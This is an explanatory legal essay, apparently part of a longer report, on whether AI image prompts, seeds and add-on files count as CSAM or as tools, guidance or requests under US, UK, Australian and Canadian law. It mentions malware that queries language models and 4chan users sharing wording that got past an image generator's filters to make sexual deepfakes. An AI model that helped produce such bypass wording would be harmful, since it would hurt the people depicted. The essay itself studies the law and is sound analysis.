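Attackers can make these searches harder. Google found newer samples of PROMPTSTEAL in which the makers had begun to disguise the code. QUIETVAULT may not need its own key because it uses AI tools the victim has already installed, and malware that runs a downloaded model on the victim's computer needs no key. Defenders can also mistake other traffic for requests to a model. The internet company Akamai examined one suspicious program expecting to find model-generated code, but its makers had only disguised its traffic as requests to a language model.

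## Is a prompt with a seed legally an image?

US federal law might treat a prompt with a seed as an image, because its definition covers some data that can't yet be viewed as a picture. Judges have ruled that image files meet that definition and, by a narrow vote, that a web link does not. Based on those decisions, a prompt for a hosted model is probably not an image. A full set of generation parameters is a closer case if the recipient already has the weights. The question matters most for the sender, since a recipient who runs the prompt ends up with an ordinary image file.

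### "Capable of conversion"

The main federal offences involving CSAM apply to a "visual depiction". Section 2256(5) of title 18, part of the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, lists what that term includes. The list began in 1986 with undeveloped film and videotape, and Congress has extended it twice:

- In 1996 it added data stored on a computer disk or by electronic means, if the data is "capable of conversion into a visual image".
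- In 2008 it added data of this kind that someone has transmitted by any means, "whether or not stored in a permanent format".

A message with a prompt and a seed is data stored on both the sender's and the recipient's phones. The remaining question is whether running a model counts as "conversion". Section 2256 does not define that word or limit how much the software may add.

A visual depiction is CSAM only if it shows sexually explicit conduct and belongs to one of three groups: depictions whose production involved a real minor, computer images that an ordinary viewer would take for images of a real minor, and depictions "created, adapted, or modified" to show an identifiable minor.

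Some of this wording fits a prompt badly. An ordinary person who looks at the message sees only text, but the same person would see only code in an unopened image file, so the law must mean viewing after conversion. The word "created" raises a stronger objection, because nobody has created a picture until somebody runs the prompt for the first time. This objection is much weaker if the sender has already made the picture and is passing on its generation parameters.

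Congress added a separate offence, section 1466A, in 2003. It covers obscene depictions of minors, including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor never existed. Sexual material is obscene in US law if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* repeats the 1996 wording about data but lacks the 2008 addition. The omission makes little difference for a saved message, since the phone stores it "by electronic means".

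### Film and image files

Courts first faced the problem with film. In *United States v. Smith* (1986), a man had photographed three teenage girls in various stages of nudity and sent the film to be developed. He argued that undeveloped film was not a visual depiction because nobody could see anything on it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that film needs elaborate processing before an image appears, but ruled against him. It reasoned that otherwise people could trade such film freely as long as nobody developed it.

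The same court extended this reasoning to computer files eleven years later. Mark Hockings, convicted over GIF images, argued that a GIF file was only computer data. His conduct came before the 1996 amendment, so the judges had to apply the older definition, which listed film and videotape. Writing for the court in *United States v. Hockings*, Molloy (1997) said the word "includes" left room for other items. The court held that it didn't matter that a program had to decompress the file first, because the image "starts and ends pornographically".

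In *United States v. Thomas* (1996), another appeals court had reached the same result for GIF files under the obscenity laws. In a passage Molloy quotes, the court wrote that people could view the images on a distant screen or print them there, however the images had travelled.

England reached a similar position in a slightly different way. Under section 7 of the Protection of Children Act 1978, a photograph includes electronically stored data that is "capable of conversion into a photograph". Parliament added those words in 1994, along with a matching rule for pseudo-photographs, which are images that look like photographs. In *R v Fellows and Arnold*, reported in 1997, the Court of Appeal applied the older text to a computer archive of pictures that other people could access over the internet. It held that the data on the disk was a copy of a photograph, though not itself a photograph,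 because a computer could turn it into an exact reproduction of the original.

The idea of a copy fits a file scanned from a print, where the data comes from the picture. It fits generation parameters less well, because the picture is generated from them. A prosecutor could instead rely on the 1994 wording, which mentions only conversion.

### A link to somebody else's pictures

The American decision closest to a case about a prompt is about a link. Joshua Navrestad, a soldier at a US base in Germany, used the base's internet café to chat with a New Hampshire police detective he believed was a 15-year-old boy. When the detective asked for pictures, Navrestad found a public folder of CSAM on Yahoo! Briefcase, a file storage service, looked through it and sent a link. Clicking the link opened a list of files, and clicking a file opened a picture.

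A military judge convicted Navrestad of distributing and possessing child pornography, but in May 2008 the highest military appeals court overturned both convictions, three to two. Erdmann (2008), in *U.S. v. Navrestad*, wrote for the majority that the data in a link converts into an address, not an image. The link gave the recipient a path to a separate server that held the pictures. An attached file, by contrast, is "capable of conversion into an image independent of other factors".

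The government had argued that the pictures were only a click away. The majority thought the government was confusing how Navrestad had supposedly distributed something with what he had distributed. The possession charge failed because, although he had viewed the pictures, he couldn't download them to a device of his own and had no control over the folder. The court upheld his convictions for attempting to entice a minor and attempting to send a minor obscene material.

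Chief Judge Effron and one colleague dissented, focusing on what the link let its recipient do. Navrestad had picked a set of 52 pictures for a particular person, who could open them almost at once. Effron wrote that this was, in practice, no different from receiving the files. A link was even more efficient, since one short message could deliver hundreds of pictures.

Effron borrowed this approach from a civil case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about links to software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The defendants had compared a link to a newspaper that prints the address of a bookshop selling obscene books. The court replied that the authorities can act against a bookshop before many people visit it, while a link can spread material worldwide before anyone can stop it. The majority in *Navrestad* did not dispute this, but answered that helping people reach material may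 justify charging someone with aiding its distribution, a charge prosecutors had not used.

The charge did make a difference in *United States v. Hair* (2006), an unpublished decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. According to Erdmann, Hair had sent a link to his own Yahoo! Briefcase, and the court upheld his convictions for transporting and attempting to transport child pornography. Prosecutors had argued that he helped Yahoo transport the pictures. Unlike Navrestad, he also controlled the folder. The two decisions are therefore compatible, and prosecutors can use *Hair* to pursue a sender without showing that the message was itself a picture.

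*Navrestad* has limited weight as a precedent. Civilian courts need not follow a military court, and the decision came five months before Congress added transmitted data to the definition. But that amendment might not have changed the result, because transmitted data must still be capable of conversion into an image.

### Three messages about a cat

Suppose a country bans pictures of cats holding signs and copies the American definition word for word. Three residents each break the spirit of the law in a different way.

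In the first case, someone sends a friend the prompt "A cat holding a sign that says hello world" to paste into a hosted model. On the majority's approach in *Navrestad*, this is hardly an image. A computer elsewhere generates the picture, and the message is even less connected to a picture than a link is, because a link leads to a picture that already exists. The provider might rewrite the prompt, refuse it, or have changed the model since the sender tried it.

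Effron's approach doesn't help the prosecution much either, since it relied partly on Navrestad having selected particular pictures, and a prompt without a seed doesn't select any. The prosecution would have a better case if the service let users share a link that contained the prompt and seed and generated the picture when clicked. That link would seem the same as Navrestad's to the person clicking it, but the similarity would persuade only a court that preferred the dissent.

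The second resident sends the full generation parameters to a friend who already has the weights, the software and the same type of graphics card. The prosecution has a serious case here. The friend's computer turns the data into a picture without any further choices, and in tests by Conde and colleagues an exact rerun reproduced every pixel. Film also needed an elaborate process to produce a picture, and a GIF file needs a program to display it. The requirement that data be self-contained comes from the judges in *Navrestad* and is not in the definition.

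The defence can reply that film and GIF files already contain the picture. Developing chemicals are the same for every photograph, and neither they nor the program that opens a GIF adds any detail about the cat. With generation parameters, the model supplies almost all the detail. If software may supply that much, almost any data can count as an image. For example, if two friends owned the same digital calendar of twelve cats, with a program that opens a picture when they type its number, the text "7" would be capable of conversion into the cat for July.

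Few people would call a "7" a picture of a cat. But the comparison is imperfect because the July cat is already in the calendar, while the weights contain no finished picture of the cat with the sign. Generation parameters make a computer calculate the picture, whereas a GIF file contains it and a link leads to a stored copy. Neither line of cases deals with instructions for calculating a picture.

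The defence could also object that the message would be an image for one recipient and not for another. Someone with no model can't convert it, and someone with a different graphics card may get a visibly different cat. This argument is weaker than it looks because the definition requires only "a visual image". A near-duplicate or an equivalent output that still showed a cat with a sign would satisfy it.

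But if data qualifies when it can be converted into any banned picture, the prompt alone could qualify too. Suppose the country bans only cats with misspelt signs. The same prompt will produce a misspelt sign with some seeds and a correct one with others, so it is capable of conversion into a banned picture before anyone has made one. People who sent the prompt innocently would be sending banned data.

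The seed narrows the prosecution's reading by tying the message to one picture on a given set-up. It is also evidence of what the sender knew, which matters because the federal offences require a person to act knowingly. Somebody who shares a particular seed has probably seen the picture it produces.

The third resident sends a learned embedding. If its numbers describe the café's cat in general, the file doesn't convert into any one picture. The friend has to add a prompt and can put the cat on a beach or a sofa, so the file is closer to a tool than to an image. A grid of numbers fitted to a single video frame, as in Promptus, is made from a picture in order to reproduce it, so it is much like a GIF file or the disk in *Fellows and Arnold*. It still needs a model, so the majority in *Navrestad* might not call it independent of other factors, but a court that excluded it would exclude a form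 of video compression.

Criminal courts also have reason to be cautious because, under the principles Molloy sets out, people must have fair warning that their conduct is a crime, and judges may not surprise them with a new reading of a statute. Hockings lost on this point because *Smith* had already dealt with undeveloped film. A defendant who had sent only a prompt and seed could cite *Navrestad* in reply. A court would probably hesitate to call the second resident's message an image, especially if an attempt or assistance charge fitted the facts.

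At such a trial, the prosecution would also have to generate the picture to show it to the jury. If the result didn't match the original exactly, the defence could say that its client had never seen it. Investigators would therefore want the recipient's own computer, or at least one with the same graphics card and software. If they found the finished picture on the recipient's computer, they would no longer need to prove what the message could produce.

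### What Anderegg decided

An August 2026 ruling makes the legal position of people who generate images at home more important. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what seemed to be AI-generated CSAM to a child's account. The user had told the child that he made the pictures by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, who had allegedly installed the model on his own laptop with added components. They found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them sexually explicit pictures of children, according to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Anderegg*.

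Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing and distributing obscene images of minors. They also charged him with possessing at least one such image and with transferring obscene material to a minor under 16. All the charges concern finished pictures, and the prompts are part of the account of how he made them. The government conceded that the pictures in the charges did not show a real child and could not be linked to one.

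The trial judge dismissed the possession charge because of the constitutional right to free speech, and left the other three in place. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion, which rests on four Supreme Court decisions:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects a person who keeps obscene material at home. Police had found three reels of film in Stanley's house.
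- *New York v. Ferber* (1982) lets states ban the distribution of sexual images of real children, obscene or not, because making them involves abuse and circulating them prolongs the harm.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) applies this reasoning to possession at home, since a ban might shrink the market for such images.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors. It covered images that were not obscene, and no real child needed to be involved.

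Anderegg's pictures fell between these decisions, being obscene, wholly virtual and kept at home. The table shows where his case leaves the law.

| Material | Keeping it at home | Distributing it |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene, adults only | Protected | A crime |
| Real children | A crime | A crime |
| Wholly virtual, not obscene | Protected | Protected |
| Wholly virtual, obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit | Still charged |

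The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the charge required proof of a link with interstate commerce, such as the laptop having crossed state lines or Anderegg having downloaded Stable Diffusion. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. They also rejected the argument that *Stanley* covers only material about adults, because that decision depended on the privacy of the home.

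The government's other arguments were about protecting real children. It said that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, that viewing them might make abuse seem normal, and that a ban would reduce demand for images of real abuse. It also said that convincing fakes made it harder to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. That ruling left open whether evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" with abuse could justify a ban, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had mostly repeated its earlier arguments. The judges reviewed some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive.

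They were uneasy about the outcome, and Judge Lee, joined by one of his two colleagues, added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. He noted that two justices had warned in 2002 that technology might one day make the laws on real images impossible to enforce, and he cited experts who think this may already have happened. He also suggested, though the government had not argued it, that demand for virtual images might add to demand for real ones as training material, because researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image models. The appeal record contained too little evidence to decide that question.

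Calvert (2026) likewise argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the case shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The ruling applies to Anderegg's circumstances and doesn't strike down the possession offence for everyone. Courts in other circuits may disagree with it.

### Sending the prompt and making the picture at home

Suppose Anderegg had sent another adult a prompt, a seed and the other settings, but no pictures. Suppose the recipient had then used those settings at home to generate an obscene, wholly virtual image and had shown it to nobody.

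In the Seventh Circuit, the recipient could probably keep the picture without committing a federal crime, but making it could still be a crime. Section 1466A prohibits producing, distributing or receiving such an image, and its text has no exemption for people who make one only for themselves. By switching from files to prompts, the recipient would risk a charge of producing an image instead of receiving one. Both offenses fall under the same subsection and carry the same penalties.

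This result is odd because someone who generates a picture has to produce it before they can possess it. Anderegg had also claimed a right to make the images privately at home, according to Quimbee, but the trial judge kept the production charge, and the appeal covered only possession. If a higher court considered the question, the government could cite the Supreme Court decisions holding that *Stanley* gives no right to buy, import or transport obscene material. Anderegg could answer that those decisions concerned material moving through commerce, while a picture made on a laptop doesn't have to leave the house.

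If a message containing a prompt and seed is legally an image, sending it is distribution, just as attaching the picture would be. If it isn't, prosecutors can't charge the sender with distributing an image. They would have to rely on offences such as attempt, conspiracy or helping the recipient to produce an image, and section 1466A covers attempts and conspiracies. The message could still help establish federal jurisdiction, because an internet communication that furthers the offence counts under the section as a link with interstate commerce.

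The production charge therefore keeps this route from becoming a large gap in the law. If courts protected private production as they now protect private possession, the recipient might commit no crime at any stage. The sender would then be harder to convict of helping, since there would be no crime to help with, and the case could depend entirely on whether the message itself was legally an image.

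None of this protects pictures of real children. *Ferber* and *Osborne* still apply to images made by abusing a child, including images kept at home. In 2002 the Supreme Court left open the status of pictures altered to show a real child in a sexual scene, but observed that they "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. The IWF found that some offenders use add-on files for named children, and their output would fall into this group if the child is recognisable. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is. A recipient who generated such a picture at home from a shared prompt could not rely on the *Anderegg* ruling.

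## Which other offences reach the prompt, the request or the instructions?

Someone who sends a prompt and a seed can commit a crime even if the message doesn't legally count as an image. A prosecutor might charge the sender with supplying a tool, possessing instructions or asking for a picture, and in some countries a written description of child abuse is illegal in itself. These offences differ most in what the sender must have known or intended.

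### The prompt as a tool

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for "facilitating the creation" of them. A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", and the Act calls one made or adapted for this use a "CSA image-generator". It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a CSA image-generator. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

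Read literally, the definition covers many prompts. A prompt saved on a phone is information in electronic form, and someone who writes one to get an illegal picture has made it for that use. A detailed prompt may fit the definition better than a general-purpose image model, which its developers built to make all sorts of pictures.

Suppose the country that banned pictures of cats with signs also copied section 72. A resident who writes "A cat holding a sign that says hello world" to get round the ban has made a tool, but a novelist who types the same sentence into a story has not. Police can't distinguish the two by the words alone, so they would need other evidence of purpose, such as a message explaining what the sentence is for. A model name and a seed beside the sentence would show that it was a prompt.

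The defence can first argue that "image-generator" is an odd name for a prompt, which generates nothing until somebody runs a model. Lord Hoffmann said in *MacDonald v Dextra Accessories* (2005) that judges should not wholly ignore the word Parliament has chosen to define. Even if the phrase "information in electronic form" excludes prompts, it still has the obvious purpose of covering a model's weights, which are numbers and not a program in the usual sense.

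The government's account supports the narrower reading. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government told the House of Lords that the gap in the law concerned "fine-tuned models". Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The IWF found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

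Under *Pepper v Hart* (1992), judges may use a minister's statement in Parliament to interpret a statute, but only if the statute is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result. A prosecutor would argue that "information in electronic form" meets none of these conditions. That argument is strong for a long prompt describing one illegal picture, but much weaker for a short phrase with ordinary uses or a jailbreak prompt that people could use for many kinds of request.

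The House of Lords also changed the wording. An earlier version, set out for Northern Ireland in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, banned making or possessing "a CSA image-generator". The government later put "thing" into the offence itself and added "service" to the definition, calling these drafting changes that did not alter the policy. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)*, Lord Clement-Jones welcomed the mention of services because modern AI often runs in the cloud rather than on the user's hard drive.

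Other members thought the offence too narrow. Baroness Kidron said it would not cover most service providers, and Lord Russell called the models designed mainly for abuse "the tip of the iceberg". They worried about general-purpose models, which the purpose test leaves out. The test could still cover a single sentence written to make an illegal picture.

A person charged with possessing a generator has a defence if someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possession or supply also has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. There are defences for preventing or investigating crime and for the work of Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, and the Act provides separately for authorised testing. But section 72 has no general defence of having a good reason, so a journalist who saved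 prompts from an offender forum might have to argue that the work helped to detect crime.

Strangely, the literal reading also allows a longer sentence for possessing a prompt than for possessing the drawing it describes. In England and Wales, possessing a prohibited drawn or cartoon image of a child carries at most three years in prison. If a prompt is a CSA image-generator, possessing the prompt for that drawing carries up to five. The Scottish version avoids this because it covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs.

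On 25 August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 and its Scottish and Northern Irish versions as not in force, so none of this had taken effect.

A similar offence for images of adults took effect on 29 June. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers making, adapting or supplying a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", which are realistic fakes that show a real adult naked or in a sexual situation. It uses the same definition of "thing", but possession alone is not a crime. The prosecution only has to prove that a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, would consider that the maker had made the thing for that use, whatever the maker privately intended. The maker has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown.

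People on 4chan shared wording that bypassed an image generator's filters to produce fake sexual images of Taylor Swift. Someone in England who posted such wording today would risk a charge under section 99, though the defence could again argue that wording is not a generator.

Parliament has used this kind of definition before. The Fraud Act 2006 bans possessing or supplying "articles" for use in fraud, and an article includes "any program or data held in electronic form". The Computer Misuse Act 1990 uses the same phrase in its offence of supplying tools for hacking. A prompt written to produce phishing emails or password-stealing code could therefore count as an article under these laws, which predate current AI models. The hacking offence requires the supplier to intend that someone will use the article for a computer crime, or to believe that this is likely, so a security researcher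 who publishes a prompt to warn others is less likely to commit it than a seller on a crime forum.

### The prompt as instructions

Since 2015 it has been a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess an item containing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually", which newspapers and officials call a "paedophile manual". An item can be anything that records information, including a text file. The maximum sentence is three years.

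The 2015 law did not cover guidance on making AI images. It defined abuse by reference to other offences, including making indecent photographs of children, but excluded pseudo-photographs, which include most realistic AI images. This became a practical problem in 2023, when the IWF found the two main guides that offenders were sharing. According to the government's factsheet, the guide to making models told readers how to train one on existing abuse images, reusing pictures of real victims.

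Section 75 of the 2026 Act closes the gap by extending the offence to guidance about "creating CSA images", including drawings. Section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland. The Scottish definition expressly includes guidance on committing the image-generator offence, so a guide to building a model would count even if it didn't explain how to use the model. Neither section was in force in late August 2026.

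A bare prompt fits this offence less well than the tool offence, because it is an instruction to a model, while advice and guidance are normally meant for a person. "A cat holding a sign that says hello world" gives a reader no advice about making pictures. The full message about the cat, with its settings and seed, is more like instructions a person could follow. If the sender also explains which words to change when the sign comes out misspelt, the message is plainly guidance.

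A prosecutor could also point to the purpose of the law, since a complete list of settings may help a beginner more than a long essay would. But Parliament has used broader words elsewhere, as in the Terrorism Act 2000, which covers information "likely to be useful" to a terrorist. A working prompt would more easily count as useful information than as advice.

The defences are wider than those for the tool offence. The accused can prove a legitimate reason for having the item, which would help researchers, journalists and teachers. The accused can also prove that they had not read it and had no reason to suspect what it contained, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for long.

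### The request

In England and Wales, asking someone else to make a fake sexual image that would show a real adult in an intimate state is itself an offence, even though the person asking has neither a tool nor an image. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added this offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66F, next to an offence of creating such an image. Both came into force on 6 February 2026.

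The prosecution must prove three things about the request:

- The accused intentionally asked for the image, in general or specific terms.
- The person shown did not consent to the request.
- The accused did not reasonably believe that they consented.

The offence applies whether or not anyone makes the image. It also covers asking for a detail to be included in an image or left out, so it could apply to someone who suggests an extra phrase for another person's prompt. The accused can escape conviction by proving a reasonable excuse.

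Typing a prompt into an AI model, such as one on your own laptop, probably doesn't count as a request under section 66F. The section covers a request "directed to a particular person or persons", or one that is available to other people. Reece-Greenhalgh's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, written while the offence was still before Parliament, describes it as asking another person to create the image. The online-safety charity SWGfL likewise refers to asking "someone else".

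The prosecution has a better argument when the model is hosted. "Person" in British statutes normally includes a company, so the user could be said to have made a request to the provider. But a provider that runs software automatically doesn't receive a request the way an artist does, and a court may be unwilling to stretch "request" that far.

Whether a prompt counts as a request to a person matters mainly when the model refuses. If the model produces the image, the user has probably committed the offence of creating one either way. If it refuses, there is no image, and the general law on attempts in England and Wales doesn't cover the creating offence, because only magistrates can try it. A user who tries ten times and is refused each time may have committed neither the creating offence nor the requesting offence, unless the prompts count as requests to a person.

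Posting the prompt in public changes this. When people on X asked Grok to undress women in photographs, anyone could read the requests. The requests were directed to a chatbot but were also available to "people generally", which section 66F covers. A defendant could reply that they were not asking any human reader to do anything.

Sharing a prompt privately can be a request too. Under the Act, a request includes any act that "could reasonably be taken to be a request", and Reece-Greenhalgh points out that a person could commit the offence without saying a word. Someone who sends a friend a prompt naming a colleague, followed by "try this", is asking the friend to make the picture, but sending the same prompt to the colleague as a warning is not a request.

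Reece-Greenhalgh saw difficulties in enforcing the new offences. The Act doesn't define "creating", so police who find a fake image may have to prove that the suspect made it rather than received it. A prompt and seed saved on the same computer could help prove this, especially if running the model again with them produces the same picture. Reece-Greenhalgh also warned that the law could criminalise teenage boys who experiment with AI and never mean to show anyone the result. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had earlier recommended against an offence of making such images, partly because it would be hard to enforce.

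| UK offence | What it requires | Main defence | Maximum sentence | In force by late August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA image-generator | A thing made or adapted for creating CSA images | Did not know or have cause to suspect (possession or supply) | 5 years | No |
| Intimate image generator | A reasonable person would see that as its use | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | 3 years | Yes |
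| Guidance on creating CSA images | Possession of an item containing it | Legitimate reason, or had not read it and had no reason to suspect | 3 years | No |
| Requesting an intimate image | Intentional request, without consent or reasonable belief in it | Reasonable excuse | 6 months | Yes |

### Offers and requests in American law

The closest American offence concerns what people say about the material. Since 2003, it has been a federal crime to advertise, promote, distribute or solicit "any material or purported material" in a way that presents it as illegal images of minors, either images of an actual minor or obscene images of any minor, real or not. Lawyers call the selling side of this "pandering". The speaker must believe the material is of that kind or intend someone else to believe it. The sentence is between five and 20 years.

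The Supreme Court upheld the law in *United States v. Williams* (2008) by seven votes to two. Michael Williams had posted in a public chat room that he had pictures of a toddler to trade. An undercover agent replied, and Williams later posted a link to images of real children. The Court held that the right to free speech does not protect offers to provide illegal material or requests to obtain it. The crime is complete even if the material doesn't exist, just as an offer to sell drugs is still an offer when the seller has none.

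That could help a prosecutor whose case is based on a prompt. If a seller advertises a message as containing illegal pictures, that claim may be enough even if it is false or doubtful, and the court would not need to decide whether generation parameters are an image. A seller who accurately describes the message as text for use with a model has a better defence, because the law refers to material that "is, or contains" a picture.

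Justice Scalia also wrote for the majority that the part of the law on actual minors does not cover someone who offers virtual images as virtual. For that part to apply, the speaker must believe, or want the listener to believe, that the children are real. The other part can still apply if the images are obscene, even though no child exists. Justice Souter, who dissented with Justice Ginsburg, objected that the government could now punish people for offering pictures that it could not punish them for having.

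*Williams* was about a conversation between people, so it is unclear how it applies to someone who asks a hosted model for a picture. Attempted production may describe that conduct better than solicitation. The general federal solicitation law would not apply, because it covers only crimes involving physical force.

### When the words themselves are illegal

In Australia, a prompt can be illegal material before anyone runs it. Federal law defines child abuse material to include material that "describes" a person under 18 in certain sexual situations, if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances. New South Wales has a similar law for children under 16. Neither law requires a picture, a real child or a minimum length.

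In February 2026 a magistrate at Blacktown Local Court in Sydney found a novelist guilty of child abuse material offences over an erotic book. Its main character was 18 but pretended to be a small child. A prompt that describes only the abuse might be easier to prosecute than a novel, because it lacks the plot and characters that the defence can use to argue for literary merit.

Canadian law covers writing whose "dominant characteristic" is describing, for a sexual purpose, illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. It separately covers writing that advocates or counsels such activity. A one-line prompt for an illegal picture may contain only such a description, though the writer could argue that its purpose was to instruct software.

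*R. v. Sharpe* (2001) concerned a man who possessed written stories as well as photographs. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the ban on possession but made an exception for written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for personal use. On that reasoning, someone who writes a prompt and shows it to nobody may be protected, but the protection ends if they send it to a friend. The exception would not cover a prompt copied from a forum, because somebody else wrote it.

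A later case shows the risk to ordinary literature. Quebec prosecutors charged the horror writer Yvan Godbout over a passage describing child abuse in his retelling of *Hansel and Gretel*. In 2020 a judge acquitted him and held that part of the definition was unconstitutional because it could catch works that did not encourage abuse. Courts in other provinces do not have to follow that ruling.

American law is narrower. Its main child pornography offences cover only visual depictions, but obscenity law can cover words. In *Kaplan v. California* (1973) the Supreme Court held that a book with no pictures can be obscene. Prosecutors seldom bring such cases, though in *United States v. Arthur* (2022) a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of a man whose website published stories about child sexual abuse. A jury must decide whether the work as a whole has serious value. A prompt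 is an unusual thing to test this way, because its writer may care only about the picture it produces.

Laws on text work best on prompts that describe the abuse openly. They don't cover a learned embedding, which is only numbers, or a prompt that uses a made-up word to trigger an add-on file. "Zorvik on a beach" describes nothing illegal, whatever somebody has trained the file to draw. A tool offence could still apply to both. A character file that describes a child for sexual role-play, however, could be illegal in Australia even if no model ever plays the part.

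### Helping someone else

General laws on assisting crime can apply to a prompt whether it is a picture, a tool or a manual. In England and Wales, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime if the person intends to encourage or assist it, or believes that it will happen and that their act will help. The crime itself does not have to take place.

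Someone who sends a friend a prompt and seed for CSAM, expecting the friend to run them, has probably already committed an offence by helping, because the friend would commit an offence by making the image. This charge is available now, whereas the tool offence was not yet in force in August. If the other person's crime is only a request under section 66F, the prosecution must prove that the accused intended to encourage or assist the request. Proving that the accused believed it would be made is not enough.

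American law on aiding a crime normally requires that somebody commit the crime. The helper must also intend the crime to happen, and that intent is easier to show for a message to one person than for a public post.

The best-known American case about published instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A man hired to kill a woman and her disabled son in Maryland followed *Hit Man*, a book of detailed directions for contract murder, and killed them and the boy's nurse. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding the murders. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that free speech rights did not block the claim, because instructions can be part of a crime and not just an argument for it.

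The publisher of *Hit Man* made the case unusually easy by agreeing, for that stage of the proceedings, that it intended criminals to use the book. It later settled. The operator of a website that hosts millions of image prompts makes no such admission, and almost all the site's users want harmless pictures. A person who posts one prompt on an offender forum, with a note on what it produces, is much closer to the publisher's position.

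Volokh (2005) argues in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* that intent alone is a poor way to separate lawful information from unlawful help. A chemistry teacher, a journalist and a criminal may publish the same facts, and juries may infer bad intent from an author's unpopular opinions. Volokh would mainly allow punishment in three situations: when a speaker gives information to a few people knowing they are likely to use it for crime, when published information has almost no lawful use, and when the possible harm is extraordinarily serious, as with nuclear or biological weapons.

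A prompt sent privately to someone who wants an illegal picture falls within the first situation. A published prompt and seed for one such picture may fall within the second, which Volokh illustrates with computer passwords. Like a password, a long seed conveys no ideas. The I2P test set is different because researchers use its prompts to check whether safeguards work. A jailbreak prompt is also different if it is published to show that a model has a flaw.

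### Can an ordinary sentence become contraband?

One objection to all these laws, which did not arise with photographs, is that the writer of a prompt doesn't control what a model produces from it. "A cat holding a sign" might produce a cat today and something offensive after an update or with an unfamiliar add-on file. If a prompt's legality depends on the output, people can't know what they are allowed to write, and a developer could change the legal status of millions of old messages by updating the model.

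The usual reply is that these offences punish a person's purpose or knowledge. Someone whose prompt about a cat accidentally produces an illegal picture did not write the prompt for that use, request that picture or intend to help anyone make it. The Supreme Court relied on the same idea in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) when it upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration. It read the ban to cover only people who purposefully solicit or assist specific unlawful acts, which excluded ordinary advice and sympathy.

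This reply is convincing for requests and assistance. It is also convincing for people who make a tool, because liability under section 72 depends on what they made it for.

Section 72 works less well for possession. If somebody writes a prompt to produce CSAM and posts it online, a moderator who saves a copy possesses a thing made for that use, if the section is read literally. The moderator can't use the defence of ignorance because they know what the prompt is, even though they didn't share the purpose that made it illegal. Parliament could avoid much of this difficulty by adding the defence of legitimate reason that it gave to people who possess manuals.

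Intent does not fully settle how the Australian laws apply either, since their definition depends on how the words read. But those laws largely avoid the objection about unpredictable models, because whether reasonable people find a description offensive does not depend on what a model generates from it. An ordinary sentence about a cat does not become an offensive description even if a model draws something offensive from it.

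## Should the law aim at the model, the add-on file or the service?

The law has good reason to aim at services and at add-on files made for abuse, and less reason to aim at general-purpose models. Anyone can reword a prompt in seconds, so a ban on one wording achieves little. Models, add-on files and services take more work to make, there are fewer of them, and most have a maker or host the authorities can identify. Removing one can also disable many prompts. For example, if nobody can get the add-on file for the café's cat, every message that relies on it will produce a different cat.

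### The trade in add-on files

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many such files people share openly. The researchers searched CivitAI for models tagged "Celebrity", nearly all of which made realistic pictures of a particular real person. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded a total of 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five of the models were LoRAs.

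The researchers also manually labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families on CivitAI and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Some of the people were little-known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

It is harder to tell how many of the files were meant for sexual pictures, because the researchers chose not to generate any images and relied on names, tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and 0.2 per cent "nude". CivitAI banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid more explicit words.

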